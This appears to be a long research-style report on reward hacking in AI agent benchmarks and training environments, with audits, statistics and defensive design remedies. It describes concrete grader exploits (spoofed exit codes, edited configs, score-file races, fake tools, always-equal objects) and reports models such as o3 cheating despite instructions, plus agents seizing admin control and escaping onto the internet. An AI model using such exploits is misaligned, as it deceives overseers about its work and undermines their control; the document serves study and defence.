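GenProg repairs faulty programs by artificial evolution, using tests to score each variant. In some experiments, researchers stored the correct output in text files and rewarded variants whose output was close to it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that after several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One variant had deleted the text files when it ran, and with the files gone, the test gave every variant a perfect score.

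A grader could make this mistake in two simple ways. If it reads a missing file as an empty one, a program that prints nothing matches the expected output exactly. If it goes through the expected output line by line and counts mismatches, an empty list gives zero mismatches whatever the program prints. The second explanation fits the anecdote better, because every variant benefited.

The deletion gave every variant the same score, so the variant responsible gained little advantage over the others. But it stopped the search from working, because evolution can't favour better repairs when all scores are equal. The deletion was also easy to notice, whereas a variant that had changed the files to match its own wrong output would have been the only one with a perfect score, and the researchers might have mistaken it for a successful repair.

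GenProg also found loopholes without tampering with the grader. When a test checked only that a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, it produced programs that slept forever. In the notation above, E stayed the same in both cases, and the fault was in g.

### How graders become exposed

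A coding agent usually works in a container, an isolated system started from an image like those in SWE-bench. The simplest way to grade its work is to run the tests in the same container, but the grader then depends on a system that the agent was free to change.

One common weakness is trusting the test runner's exit code, the number a program returns to the program that started it. Zero conventionally means that nothing went wrong, and a test runner should return it only if every test has passed, so a harness may treat zero as a pass. But the runner often loads the agent's code into its own process. If that code ends the process early with a zero, the harness records a pass even though no test has run.

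*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar weakness in a 1997 student competition in which programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by choosing squares extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. The organisers' rules counted a crash as a forfeit, even when the other player had caused it.

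Test runners often read configuration files in the project folder to decide which tests to run and how to report the results. The agent needs to edit that folder to do its job, so it may be able to edit the configuration files too. Restoring the original test files before grading doesn't fix this if the harness leaves a changed configuration file in place.

An object returned by the agent can also control the grader's comparison. In Python, either object in an equality check can define what "equal" means. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 returned an object with the right size and type that counted as equal to anything, so it matched the correct answer when the grader compared them. In another run, o3 replaced the evaluation function in memory with one that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program for every problem.

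In some harnesses, the test script writes the score to a file, which the harness then reads. If the agent can write to that file, it can choose its own score. Checking the file before the tests start isn't enough if a program the agent left running can still change it. This creates a race condition in which the last program to write to the file before the harness reads it sets the score.

A grader may also rely on information from the agent's computer. One task in SETA, a set of training tasks for agents that use a command line, is to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The grader runs a standard tool that lists the available resolutions. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent replaced this tool with a script that printed the three expected lines. Other agents passed the task with empty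 software packages that had the right names, or with a dummy process that looked like the display program. Checking that the tool was genuine would not have prevented the other two exploits.

Designers often put a protective sandbox around the agent's code to prevent such changes, but the sandbox can fail silently. Suppose the harness runs the code without a sandbox whenever the sandbox won't start. The tests work normally either way, so the failure goes unnoticed in honest runs. If the sandbox fails on 5% of machines and the agent makes eight attempts at each task on different machines, about a third of tasks will have at least one attempt with an exposed grader. As with the copied fixes in the Huawei experiments, training strongly reinforces a lone success in a group of failures. A harness that stopped when its sandbox failed would lose those runs but would not reward exploits in them.

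### How often o3 hacked its tests

METR looked for reward hacking in tests it had run on o3 before the model's release. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR found it in 39 of 128 runs (30%). On HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, it found 8 cases in 1,087 runs (0.7%).

Not all of these involved a shared grader. The RE-Bench cases came from three tasks. On one, o3 hacked the task in all 21 runs, typically by computing the answer in advance and storing it so that its script would appear fast. On the other two, METR's examples include overwriting the grader's timer, copying the grader's answer and replacing the evaluator. Those two tasks account for 18 cases, so exploits of shared files or processes probably occurred in at most about 14% of RE-Bench runs. The HCAST examples didn't involve changes to the grader. In one, o3 ignored a C template and wrote its solution in Python.

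METR suggests that reward hacking was so much more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea of doing so. It adds that RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and that the software around the agent was different. A result from Zhong and colleagues supports the first explanation. On KernelBench, agents that could read the grader's code found a way to slow down the reference program in two attempts, one of which scored a speed-up of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without access to the code, no agent found it.

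METR also used different methods to find the cases. On RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores and then read every run on the three affected tasks. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs for people to review. METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found three cases by checking high scores and four with the monitoring model, and two of these were the same. If the methods miss cases independently, the best estimate of the true number is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which would mean the monitor found about two-thirds of them. These numbers are very small, but even if the monitor had missed half the HCAST cases, the rate there would still be only 1.5%.

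Instructions did little to stop o3. On the task that it hacked in every run, METR tried different prompts 20 times each and counted how often the model's first response included a plan to hack:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

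With 20 runs per prompt, chance could produce differences of this size, so the table is not evidence that asking for intended methods makes hacking worse. But if a prompt had halved the rate, the drop would almost certainly have been noticeable.

In at least some cases, o3 also seemed to recognise that its approach went against the user's intention. METR showed it one of its own plans, which was to find the grader's answer in memory and return it, and asked ten times whether this followed the user's intention. It answered no every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its approach was what the user wanted. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a separate check on adapted versions of such tests, also found that o3 hacked the most of five models, and that the results were sensitive to the prompt.

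### Lower rates in the US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used an AI tool to search its own logs for cheating and had people check every successful case. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. This definition doesn't require the agent to break a stated rule or know that it is cheating.

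Hamin and Edelman distinguish finding a leaked solution from what they call grader gaming. Grader gaming produced a successful solution in 0.2% of logs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench tasks, and in 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which agents have to attack a server through a known security hole. They describe these rates as lower bounds.

The SWE-bench figure combines five models. CAISI found the behaviour in 5 of 498 tasks (1%) for OpenAI's o4-mini and in none for the other four. In one case, o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check in the program fail, and it disabled the check.

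All five models also tried to edit the tests, o4-mini most often. None of these attempts worked, because the harness restored the test files before grading. METR's count for o3 includes failed attempts but Hamin and Edelman's rates don't, which is one reason the two sets of figures look so different. CAISI says failed attempts were much more common than successful ones.

The CVE-Bench cases are closer to the handover in StarCraft II than to a deleted answer file. The grader checked the server for an effect such as a crash. Several models overloaded the server until it crashed, and the grader passed them without checking whether the security hole had caused the crash. A few tasks had loopholes that several models found, so the 4.8% figure depends heavily on which tasks CAISI included.

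NIST's *Background* to the same study points out that loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair, because they penalise models that follow the spirit of the instructions. If two models can each solve 50% of tasks honestly, the one that also cheats successfully on a tenth of the rest will score 55% without being better at the work.

### How many benchmark tasks can be hacked

Audits in 2026 instead measured how often an agent could pass without doing the task if it tried to. A team at Berkeley built an agent to exploit eight well-known benchmarks. Without solving any tasks, it scored 100% on six, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). Because the team designed the agent to cheat, the scores show how exposed the benchmarks were, not how ordinary agents behave.

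Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks, told them to find shortcuts, and didn't let them see the graders' code. For 323 of the tasks (16%), at least one model found a hack. In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22%).

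The two papers appear to describe the same experiment. Both have 4,848 runs that passed the grader and 3,632 that a judging model classified as hacks, and both find 238 hackable tasks in SETA. They differ only on the other four benchmarks, which overlap, so the second team probably assigned the same hacks to tasks differently. The difference matters most for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark for comparing new models. The June paper counts 13 of the benchmark's 89 tasks as hackable and the October paper counts 47, so the true figure is best treated as unsettled.

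The judging model seems reliable enough for the overall estimate. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no mistakes. If those 49 are typical, this suggests that fewer than about 6% of such tasks are false alarms. The audit could have missed exploits that other models would find.

Zeng and colleagues then measured how much of the weakness came from sharing a computer. They took 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and moved each grader to a separate container. This container typically received a copy of the agent's working folder and some other files needed for grading. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked both versions with no help, with a list of eight published exploits, or with the grader's code. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded.

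| Help given | Grader's location | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shared | 43.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| None | Separate | 19.9 | 30.1 | 19.9 |
| Published exploits | Shared | 88.2 | 95.4 | 23.2 |
| Published exploits | Separate | 3.9 | 18.3 | 3.3 |
| Grader's code | Shared | 82.4 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| Grader's code | Separate | 89.9 | 96.1 | 78.4 |

Without help, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 succeeded less than half as often when the grader was separated from the agent, so a large part of their success depended on the shared computer. Separation made little difference to Gemini, which must have relied mostly on weak checks. The published exploits all replaced or altered programs that the grader used, and most of them stopped working when the grader was separate. Agents given the list of these exploits did worse against separate graders than agents with no help,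 presumably because they used their attempts on methods that no longer worked.

When the agents could read the grader's code, separating the grader from the agent made little difference. An agent that knows exactly what a test checks can often produce a file that passes without doing the work. In the earlier audit, for example, one test searched for a line of configuration, and an agent passed it by adding the line as a comment, which the computer ignores.

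Separation can also be incomplete. In one of the 102 tasks, the copied folder included the tests, so an agent could still replace them with its own. These results also call for caution because GPT-5.6 Sol judged which runs, including its own, counted as hacks.

### Newer models left to themselves

Agents told to cheat succeed much more often than agents cheat unprompted, but some 2026 models often cheat without being told to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collects the evidence. It cites a METR report that Opus 4.6 tried to hack the tasks in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a software benchmark, using elaborate methods to extract the grading criteria from the testing software.

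Hiding tests from an agent doesn't protect them if the grader runs the agent's code where that code can read them. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions on one software task to reveal the hidden tests. The task was one of those METR uses to measure how long a job an AI can complete. METR reported that the model cheated on these tasks more often than any other public model, and didn't consider the resulting measurement robust.

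The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero lists one benchmark on which they generally did, except for Claude models, and another, SpecBench, on which they hacked less. He also reports that models that behave well on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions. This would help explain the mixed results, because a stronger model has less need to cheat when tasks are easy but is better at cheating when they are hard.

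All these rates depend on the benchmark, and the 80% figure for Opus 4.6 comes from tasks still under development, so it should not be read as the model's rate of cheating on ordinary coding jobs. Rogero cites a study by the research organisation Transluce that searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring and review. The study classed nearly 2% of sessions as severe cases.

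### Whether learned exploits affect other behaviour

METR's tests don't train the models they measure, so o3 gained no reward by hacking them. METR infers that o3 had learned to do this in similar environments during training. METR called the cheating it had seen fairly harmless, because it was obvious and the models described it openly. But METR warned that rewarding such behaviour in training could favour models that scheme, and that penalising only the cases a monitor catches could teach models to hide their cheating.

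Later in 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the wider effects directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that had known exploits of the kind described here, then tested it for other misbehaviour. Rogero summarises the result as a drastic increase in deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research, although the coding tasks rewarded none of these.

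Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer, removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A company that tested such a model mainly by chatting to it could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Changing the instructions during training worked better. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model that exploiting the environment is acceptable. The model still learns to exploit the grader, but the other misbehaviour becomes much less common. One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break rules generally, but learns only the shortcut if the shortcut was permitted. Rogero says researchers still don't understand well why the method works.

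This is consistent with METR's finding that prompts had little effect on o3. METR told a model that was already trained not to cheat, while Anthropic gave permission to cheat during training to change what the model learned from cheating. But inoculation doesn't repair the grader, so a model can still pass by ending the tests early without learning to write the program.

The benefit of inoculation may also be less complete than it looks. Rogero cites *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, as evidence of gaps in the method. According to its subtitle, common interventions can hide misalignment "behind contextual triggers", so a model behaves well in most tests but badly when the right cue appears. Anthropic's researchers themselves recommend inoculation as one defence among several.

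The experiment used environments with exploits that the researchers already knew about, so it is evidence of what a model may learn once it is hacking successfully, but not of how often ordinary training leads to successful hacking. The effect may be weaker when exploits earn only a small part of the reward.

Other work supports this result, though it doesn't repeat the experiment exactly. Zeng and colleagues cite *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which found that fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking can also lead to other misaligned behaviour. They also cite an August 2026 post by Anthropic for the claim that exploitable environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment in language models. Anthropic also ran the original experiment, so its claim adds less evidence than an independent replication would.

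A narrower explanation is that models learn to do whatever their grader rewards. Rogero describes a study of o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. When a person's instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded, the model increasingly did what was rewarded as training went on. This could explain many hacks without any broader tendency to do harm, but it doesn't easily explain sabotage that brings no score.

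Rogero also thinks successful exploits shaped the behaviour of OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. For more than two months, agents in training had misused an internal software management system, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the agents' access, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days, the agents had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards broke out onto the internet. The sequence is consistent with training having strengthened a habit of looking for exploits, but capable agents might have found the second route without having been rewarded for using the first.

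## An audit of 147 training environments

Most of the defects described so far were found one at a time, in separate projects. General Reasoning, the company whose agents downloaded fixes from GitHub, also counted the defects it repaired in all the environments it used to train one model. *Avalon-M1* lists the counts in an appendix. They give a rough idea of which defects are common, and they include several that are rarely interesting enough to describe individually, such as crashes and badly timed submissions.

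### The training and the audit

The model has 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It works in teams of up to nine copies, in which one acts as chief executive and hires the others as specialists. They share files and a message board. Training adds up all the rewards a team's members earn during a run, then gives every member the same credit. The time limit for a run rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end.

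The 147 environments contain about 2.2 million tasks, including software projects, trading, science and games. General Reasoning wrote most of the environments itself and took others from public releases. It checked them before training, but found many faults only once agents were trying to earn reward in them. Every one to three days, it examined records of 10,000 to 100,000 runs, including every tool result, every error and the reason each run ended. It made four kinds of check:

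- whether each run followed basic rules, such as having only one final result and no infinite reward;
- how many runs the environment or the infrastructure had lost to errors;
- whether the records contained suspicious patterns, such as an agent reading the grader's files or feedback that resembled a reference solution;
- whether many runs had exactly the same score, and how the three best runs in each environment had earned theirs.

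For the last check, the team used the record of the agents' edits to rebuild their finished work, then looked at what that work did. The team confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

Identical scores across runs helped reveal bugs. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. Of 225 runs, 53 ended with exactly 28.74 points, the score for a program that printed "error" whatever the input. That score was 75% of the best honest one. The fault was in the reward, as in CoastRunners, because the scoring code worked but gave too many points to a useless program.

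The audit also found a case of a sandbox failing silently. Agents had to write a server for the Redis database in the programming language Rust. One submission was a Rust program that just started a server written in Python. The sandbox should have blocked this, but it couldn't start with the permissions available, so the grader ran the program without it.

Each kind of check can miss exploits. If a round covered 100,000 runs spread evenly over the environments, each environment would have about 680 runs, and checking the three highest-scoring would cover less than half a percent of them. That check could miss an exploit that earned only average scores. A search for suspicious patterns finds only the patterns someone thought to include.

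### What General Reasoning repaired

General Reasoning made 305 fixes in 114 repositories, each containing the code for an environment. The table shows how many repositories had at least one fix of each kind.

| Kind of fault | Typical problem | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Feedback, metadata or error messages reveal the answer | 60 |
| Recoverable solutions | The agent can find the solution in files, Git history or online, or can change what the grader reads | 14 |
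| Delegation | A program that should be new hands its work to an existing one | 15 |
| Lookup tables | A program stores the outputs for known inputs | 2 |
| Constant-answer floors | The same answer every time earns much of the score | 16 |
| Reward design | For example, reward grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Lost runs | Memory limits, stalled servers or large transfers end a run | 49 |
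| Language-model grader failures | The grader times out or gives no verdict | 11 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | Wrong reference answers, swapped inputs or impossible tasks | 34 |
| Task lists | Unstable order or empty prompts | 3 |
| Faulty termination | An answer that the grader can't score ends the run | 24 |
| Repeated submissions | The grader scores later submissions again | 48 |
| Concurrency | Agents interfere with each other through shared files, counters or graders | 24 |
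| Hidden results and false alarms | A check blocks honest work, or the agent can't see its result | 23 |

General Reasoning classifies the first six rows as reward hacks and the other eight as health and grading problems. The second group accounts for almost two-thirds of the entries. Most of these faults are ordinary software errors that would also cause trouble in a program with no learning agent.

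The most common fault, reference leakage, usually came from code meant to be helpful. Some environments returned detailed feedback, some put a result's hidden metadata into the text the agent reads, and some displayed error messages so that the agent could try again. In the SWE-rebench V2 coding tasks, every failed submission returned the name of each hidden test and whether it had passed. A test called "rejects_negative_dates" reveals a requirement even if the test's code stays hidden. An error message such as "expected 14.2, received '14 kg'" would be a worse leak, because the agent could submit 14.2 on its next attempt.

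Misgrading can reward the wrong behaviour even when the agent doesn't try to exploit it. Suppose a grader should measure what share of ten correct items the agent lists, but its code swaps the agent's list with the reference list, so it measures what share of the agent's items are correct. An agent that lists only one item,
 a correct one, scores 100% instead of 10%, while one that lists all ten along with ten wrong ones scores 50% instead of 100%. Training would teach the agent to give very short lists.

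Impossible tasks damage learning less than wrong reference answers do. In TMax-15K, another public set, 982 tasks lacked the reference programs they needed. If every attempt at a task scores zero, a method that compares attempts with each other gets no training signal from them, so the main effect is wasted computing. A wrong reference answer gives zero to a correct solution and full marks to any mistake that matches it.

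Faulty termination affected 24 environments, where a run could end on input that the grader hadn't scored. For example, an agent might submit an answer in the wrong format, such as "about twelve" where the grader needs a number. General Reasoning changed these environments to keep the run open so that the agent can correct its format. If half of all runs reach the right answer and a fifth of those have a fixable formatting error, the old rule would record a success rate of 40% instead of 50%.

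### Submissions graded more than once

Graders sometimes accept wrong answers, especially when the grader is a language model. If a wrong answer passes 10% of the time and each grading is independent, the chance of passing at least once in n submissions is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three submissions and 65% for ten. An agent that keeps submitting can therefore pass most tasks without solving any of them.

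If a grader always gives the same verdict on the same text, an agent gains nothing by resubmitting it, but each new wording may give the agent another chance to pass. Even a perfect grader is vulnerable to repeated guessing when there are few possible answers. If a question has four options and the agent learns whether each submission was right, it can find the answer within four attempts.

Repeated grading is more serious when an environment rewards every success. Training for *Avalon-M1* used the undiscounted sum of all rewards in a run, so an agent that submitted a correct one-point answer ten times could earn ten points if the environment rewarded each submission. A team could collect repeated rewards without any agent resubmitting, since nine agents could each submit the same answer once.

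The defect is that an environment meant to grade one final answer grades several. Designers may want to allow several attempts in other environments, because programmers normally run their tests many times before they finish. General Reasoning added a latch to the software kit that its environments share. The latch is a switch that stays set once a run makes its final submission.

### Two agents and one counter

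Teams create race conditions that don't affect an agent working alone. Suppose a counter records how many parts of a project a team has finished, and it stands at 5 when two agents finish different parts at almost the same time:

1. The first agent's program reads 5.
2. The second agent's program also reads 5.
3. The first adds 1 and writes 6.
4. The second adds 1 and writes 6.

The team has finished seven parts but gets credit for six. A different order of events can give the team too much credit. Suppose the grader checks whether it has already rewarded a part, tests the submission, gives the reward, and only then records it. If two agents submit the same part close together, the grader can check both submissions before it has recorded either reward, and so reward the part twice. The team would receive both rewards because training adds up the rewards of all members.

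How often this happens depends on the gap between the grader's check and its record. If two agents submit at random moments within the same minute and the gap is 50 milliseconds, the chance of a double reward is about 0.17%. Nine agents make 36 pairs, which raises the chance to about 6%. If the grader first runs tests that take 30 seconds, even two agents have a 75% chance. Agents that can message each other could agree to submit together, although *Avalon-M1* doesn't report that any team did this.

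Shared files can cause races too. If every grading uses the same temporary folder, one grading may delete its tests while another is still reading them, causing a correct solution to fail. General Reasoning fixed races in 24 environments by adding locks, which make one operation wait until another has finished, and by letting only one agent at a time use certain tools.

An environment can work correctly for one agent and still fail for a team. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, for another software kit, describes a setting that lets an environment serve several sessions at once. It is off by default, and authors should turn it on only if their environment keeps sessions separate. This is a sensible precaution against leaks between runs, but it wouldn't prevent two members of a team from updating the same counter within one session.

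### When a crash becomes a score of zero

If a run crashes before the grader gives a score, the designers can repeat it or leave it out of training. A false zero is worse. The environment catches the crash and returns a score of zero as if it had graded the work. The learning algorithm can't tell this from a real failure, so it makes whatever the agent did before the crash less likely.

A single false zero can have a large effect. General Reasoning compared the 16 attempts at a task with one another. In the standard version of this method, each attempt's training signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts are correct but one crashes and gets a zero, the crashed attempt receives a signal of −3.87, the lowest possible in a group of 16, and each of the others receives +0.26. When a team made the attempt, the signal applies to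 everything its members wrote.

*Avalon-M1* points out that false zeros from crashes tend to occur with particular behaviours, so they add bias as well as noise. If crashes were random, they would only slow learning. A 10% chance of a false zero would lower the expected reward of every behaviour by a tenth, and the best behaviour would still have the highest expected reward.

Suppose a careful agent runs a large set of tests before it submits its work and is right 80% of the time, while a careless one skips the tests and is right 60% of the time. The tests use so much memory that 30% of the careful agent's runs crash, and the environment records each crash as a zero. The careful agent's average score falls to 56%, so training favours the careless one. This happens whenever more than 25% of the careful agent's runs crash. Collecting more runs would only make the wrong conclusion look more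 certain, because it reduces the random error but not the bias.

Random false zeros can also distort the choice of tasks. General Reasoning's schedule gives priority to repeating tasks on which attempts had mixed results, since a model learns little from a task it always solves. With a 10% chance of a false zero, a group of 16 correct attempts will contain at least one zero about 81% of the time. A task that the model has already mastered would therefore continue to be repeated as if it were still difficult. This matters mostly in environments with few tasks, because the schedule includes every new task before repeating any.

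Leaving out every crashed run is also risky, because an agent that expects to fail could crash the environment on purpose to avoid a bad score. General Reasoning rejected one design for its grader partly because an agent could have turned every grade into an error this way. Agents in 25 environments probed the platform they ran on, for example by trying to kill the process that controlled their sandbox. This ended their runs, but the published account gives no sign that they were trying to avoid a grade.

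### What the counts can't show

The categories overlap, so adding rows together doesn't give the number of faulty environments. The counts in the table add up to 334, which is more than the number of fixes. The best overall figure is the 114 repositories that needed at least one fix, or 78% of the environments if each had its own repository.

A fix isn't evidence that an agent exploited anything. The clearest example is the figure of 48 for repeated submissions, which counts environments that adopted the version of the software kit with the latch. Some of them may have adopted it only as a precaution. Similarly, the 60 environments with reference leakage did reveal some form of the answer, but the count doesn't show how many runs used it. It also includes an environment whether it leaked one answer in a thousand or all of them.

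The counts also exclude repairs to the shared software kit, the sandbox platform and the harness, where a single fault could affect many environments. During training, agents attempted only 30,509 of the 2.2 million tasks, or about 1.4%, so an environment with no fix may still have faults in tasks that no agent attempted.

Answers can also leak through a model's earlier training, which no check of the environment's code would reveal. In a task about betting on past cricket matches, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, when the odds implied 57.5%. General Reasoning thinks the model may have remembered some of the results. With a small number of bets, the difference could also be luck.

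General Reasoning designed the audit, carried it out and judged the results. It also plans to release repaired versions of popular public environments, which gives it a reason to point out faults in the originals. But most of the 147 environments were its own, and a company gains little by reporting that so many of them needed repair, so the admission is fairly credible, although the table doesn't separate the company's environments from public ones.

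No independent group appears to have repeated the audit. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) lists several other audits that used different methods. One, BenchJack, found 219 flaws across 10 agent benchmarks, and another flagged over a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. These results make General Reasoning's high counts more plausible, but they can't confirm any particular figure because they mostly concern benchmarks and are based on different definitions of a flaw.

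Reports from other training teams are a closer comparison. Zhang and colleagues found leaked solutions in their own environments at Huawei, as described earlier. They also began restoring protected test files so that agents' changes couldn't affect the score. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes cleaning environments in advance, blocking attempts to fetch solutions during runs, and removing confirmed cases of hacking from the training data. Both accounts suggest that such leaks are a routine problem, but neither gives comparable counts.

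The effect on the trained model is even less clear. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites a preregistered experiment that tested whether training with leaky tests does harm on short Python problems. It found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems, which is a reason not to assume that every faulty test ruins a model. But this is one result on simple problems, where an agent may have had little reason to look for a way around the tests, so it is weak evidence about five-hour projects in which cheating can earn far more reward than honest work.

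### Xiaomi's account of its own environments

Xiaomi measured the problem by runs instead of environments. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the share of runs with confirmed hacking stayed below 2% throughout both models' training. Each training step used about 25,000 runs, so 2% would be about 500 runs per step. When the language-model grader confirmed that a run on a coding task relied on a leaked or outside answer, Xiaomi set that run's reward to zero before calculating the training signal.

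Xiaomi's figure is compatible with General Reasoning's much higher ones. Suppose 41% of environments leak answers, as 60 out of 147 would imply, and agents use the leak in 4% of their runs in those environments. If runs are spread evenly across all environments, fewer than 2% of them involve hacking. Xiaomi also counts only cases that its grader confirmed, and apparently excludes faults such as repeated submissions or wrong reference answers, which can give undeserved reward without any leak.

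Xiaomi also checked for correct work that scored zero and wrong work that passed. Before training, a coding agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent read the attempts and decided which were correct. If the second agent's judgement differed from the test result, Xiaomi reviewed the task. Four attempts are enough to expose a common fault, but an exploit that agents use in 10% of runs would appear in only about 34% of sets of four attempts.

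Xiaomi also checked for flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, by requiring the results to stay the same over eight reruns. A test that wrongly fails 5% of the time would still pass this check about 66% of the time. In training, it would then wrongly give a zero to at least one attempt in 56% of groups of 16 correct attempts. The check is therefore good at removing very unreliable tests, but not those that fail only occasionally.

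Xiaomi wrote rules to detect crashes and other infrastructure failures and exclude them from the training signal. This should prevent many false zeros, as long as the rules detect the failure. Some failures are obvious, as when Xiaomi had to restart training its larger model because the grader had become unreachable. A test that silently runs out of memory and returns a zero is much harder to detect.

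*MiMo-V2.6* doesn't break defects down by type, so we can't tell whether Xiaomi had as many races or broken tasks as General Reasoning. As described earlier, General Reasoning found leaked solutions in coding tasks that Xiaomi released, which is the closest thing to an outside check on either company.

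## Designing and testing environments against these defects

General Reasoning found many of the faults in its environments only during training, but designers can prevent many such defects before then. Each class of defect has a remedy, and usually a quick test of whether the remedy works.

| Class | Remedy | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Better integration, limits on speed and force | Halve the time step and compare scores |
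| Collision | A limit on how far bodies can overlap | Look for energy that no motor supplied |
| Misread state | Reward the event, not its display | Try to produce the display without the event |
| Stale state | Invalid values in every output before a program starts | Run the programs in the opposite order |
| Race condition | Locks and a single final submission | Submit the same work many times at once |
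| Incomplete rollback | A new repository built from the old files | Ask Git for the fix by its identifier |
| Leakage between runs | A new container for each run | Plant a marker and search for it in the next run |
| Global-state pollution | Answers and grading outside the agent's reach | Replace the local test tools and submit wrong work |

### Checks on simulated physics

A simulated creature's energy should rise only by as much as its motors and outside forces put in. A harness can check this at every step:

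E_after − E_before ≤ W + ε,

where E is the total energy, including any stored in compressed contacts, W is the work done by motors and outside forces, and ε is a small allowance for error. Suppose the allowance is 0.1% of the creature's energy. With explicit Euler and a step of 0.01 seconds, a part that oscillates at ω = 10 gains 1% per step and fails the check. At ω = 1 it gains only 0.01%, which is harmless, and passes. A body that jumps ten centimetres into a surface in one step also fails, because the contact suddenly stores energy that no motor supplied.

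The check would not have caught the seekers that surfed on boxes. OpenAI's movement rule applied force directly to the seekers, so the check would have counted the energy as legitimate work.

A speed limit stops a body from jumping past a wall between collision checks, but it doesn't stop an agent from slowly forcing a ramp through a corner. To catch that, the harness can measure how deeply solid bodies overlap and end the run if the overlap exceeds, say, a fifth of the thinner body's thickness.

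Ending the run can create a new exploit, though. If a task deducts one point per step, an agent that breaks the physics early loses fewer points than one that finishes slowly. The harness can prevent this by giving such runs the worst possible score, as long as legitimate behaviour rarely triggers the check.

The way a programmer writes a limit check can determine whether it catches an invalid number. Robert Feldt's aircraft lander may have passed because its force was invalid and the grader failed a landing only when "force > limit", which is false for an invalid number. A grader that passes a landing only when "force ≤ limit" would reject it, because that comparison is also false. Neither check catches a force that has rolled over to zero, so the simulator also has to detect overflow when it happens.

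Rerunning a trained agent in a second simulator can expose faults that nobody thought to check for, because two separately written programs are unlikely to have the same bug. The easiest version of this test uses the same simulator with half the time step. For the spring at ω = 10, halving the step reduces the factor by which energy falsely grows over ten seconds from about 21,000 to about 150. A gait that doesn't depend on such errors should score nearly the same at both time steps.

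Running the agent in a different physics engine is a stronger test, but some drop in score is normal because engines treat friction and contact differently. A collapse in score is more informative. Ha and Schmidhuber saw one when they moved agents from their learned model of Doom to the real game. The second simulator also needs its own movement rules and reward code, because copying them would copy any errors they contain.

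### Checks on memory, files and repositories

Leftover data can be mistaken for a program's result only if it looks valid, exists when the program runs and is somewhere the program can access. Filling every output with invalid values before the run makes leftovers look wrong. Changing the order of execution means that the right answer may not exist yet when the program runs. Starting a fresh process stops the program from reading the old program's memory, but it doesn't remove files or database contents. The same methods work outside GPU benchmarks. For example, a harness can delete the old score file before each test and treat a missing file as an error.

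To roll back a repository, designers can copy the old files into an empty folder and start a new Git history there. This is more reliable than deleting branches and tags because the later commits never enter the new repository. To test the result, designers can look up the fixing commit in Git by its identifier, which should return an error. They can then search the whole disk for a distinctive line from the fix, which can find copies in caches and build folders.

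Replacing a project's history with a single new commit also removes the earlier history, which programmers legitimately use. Xiaomi kept the history up to the starting commit. *IQuest-Q1* removed Git history from Terminal-Bench tasks that didn't need it. For tasks that did, it checked the agent's commands before running them. Checking commands seems less reliable than removing the data, since an agent may find a command that the check doesn't recognise.

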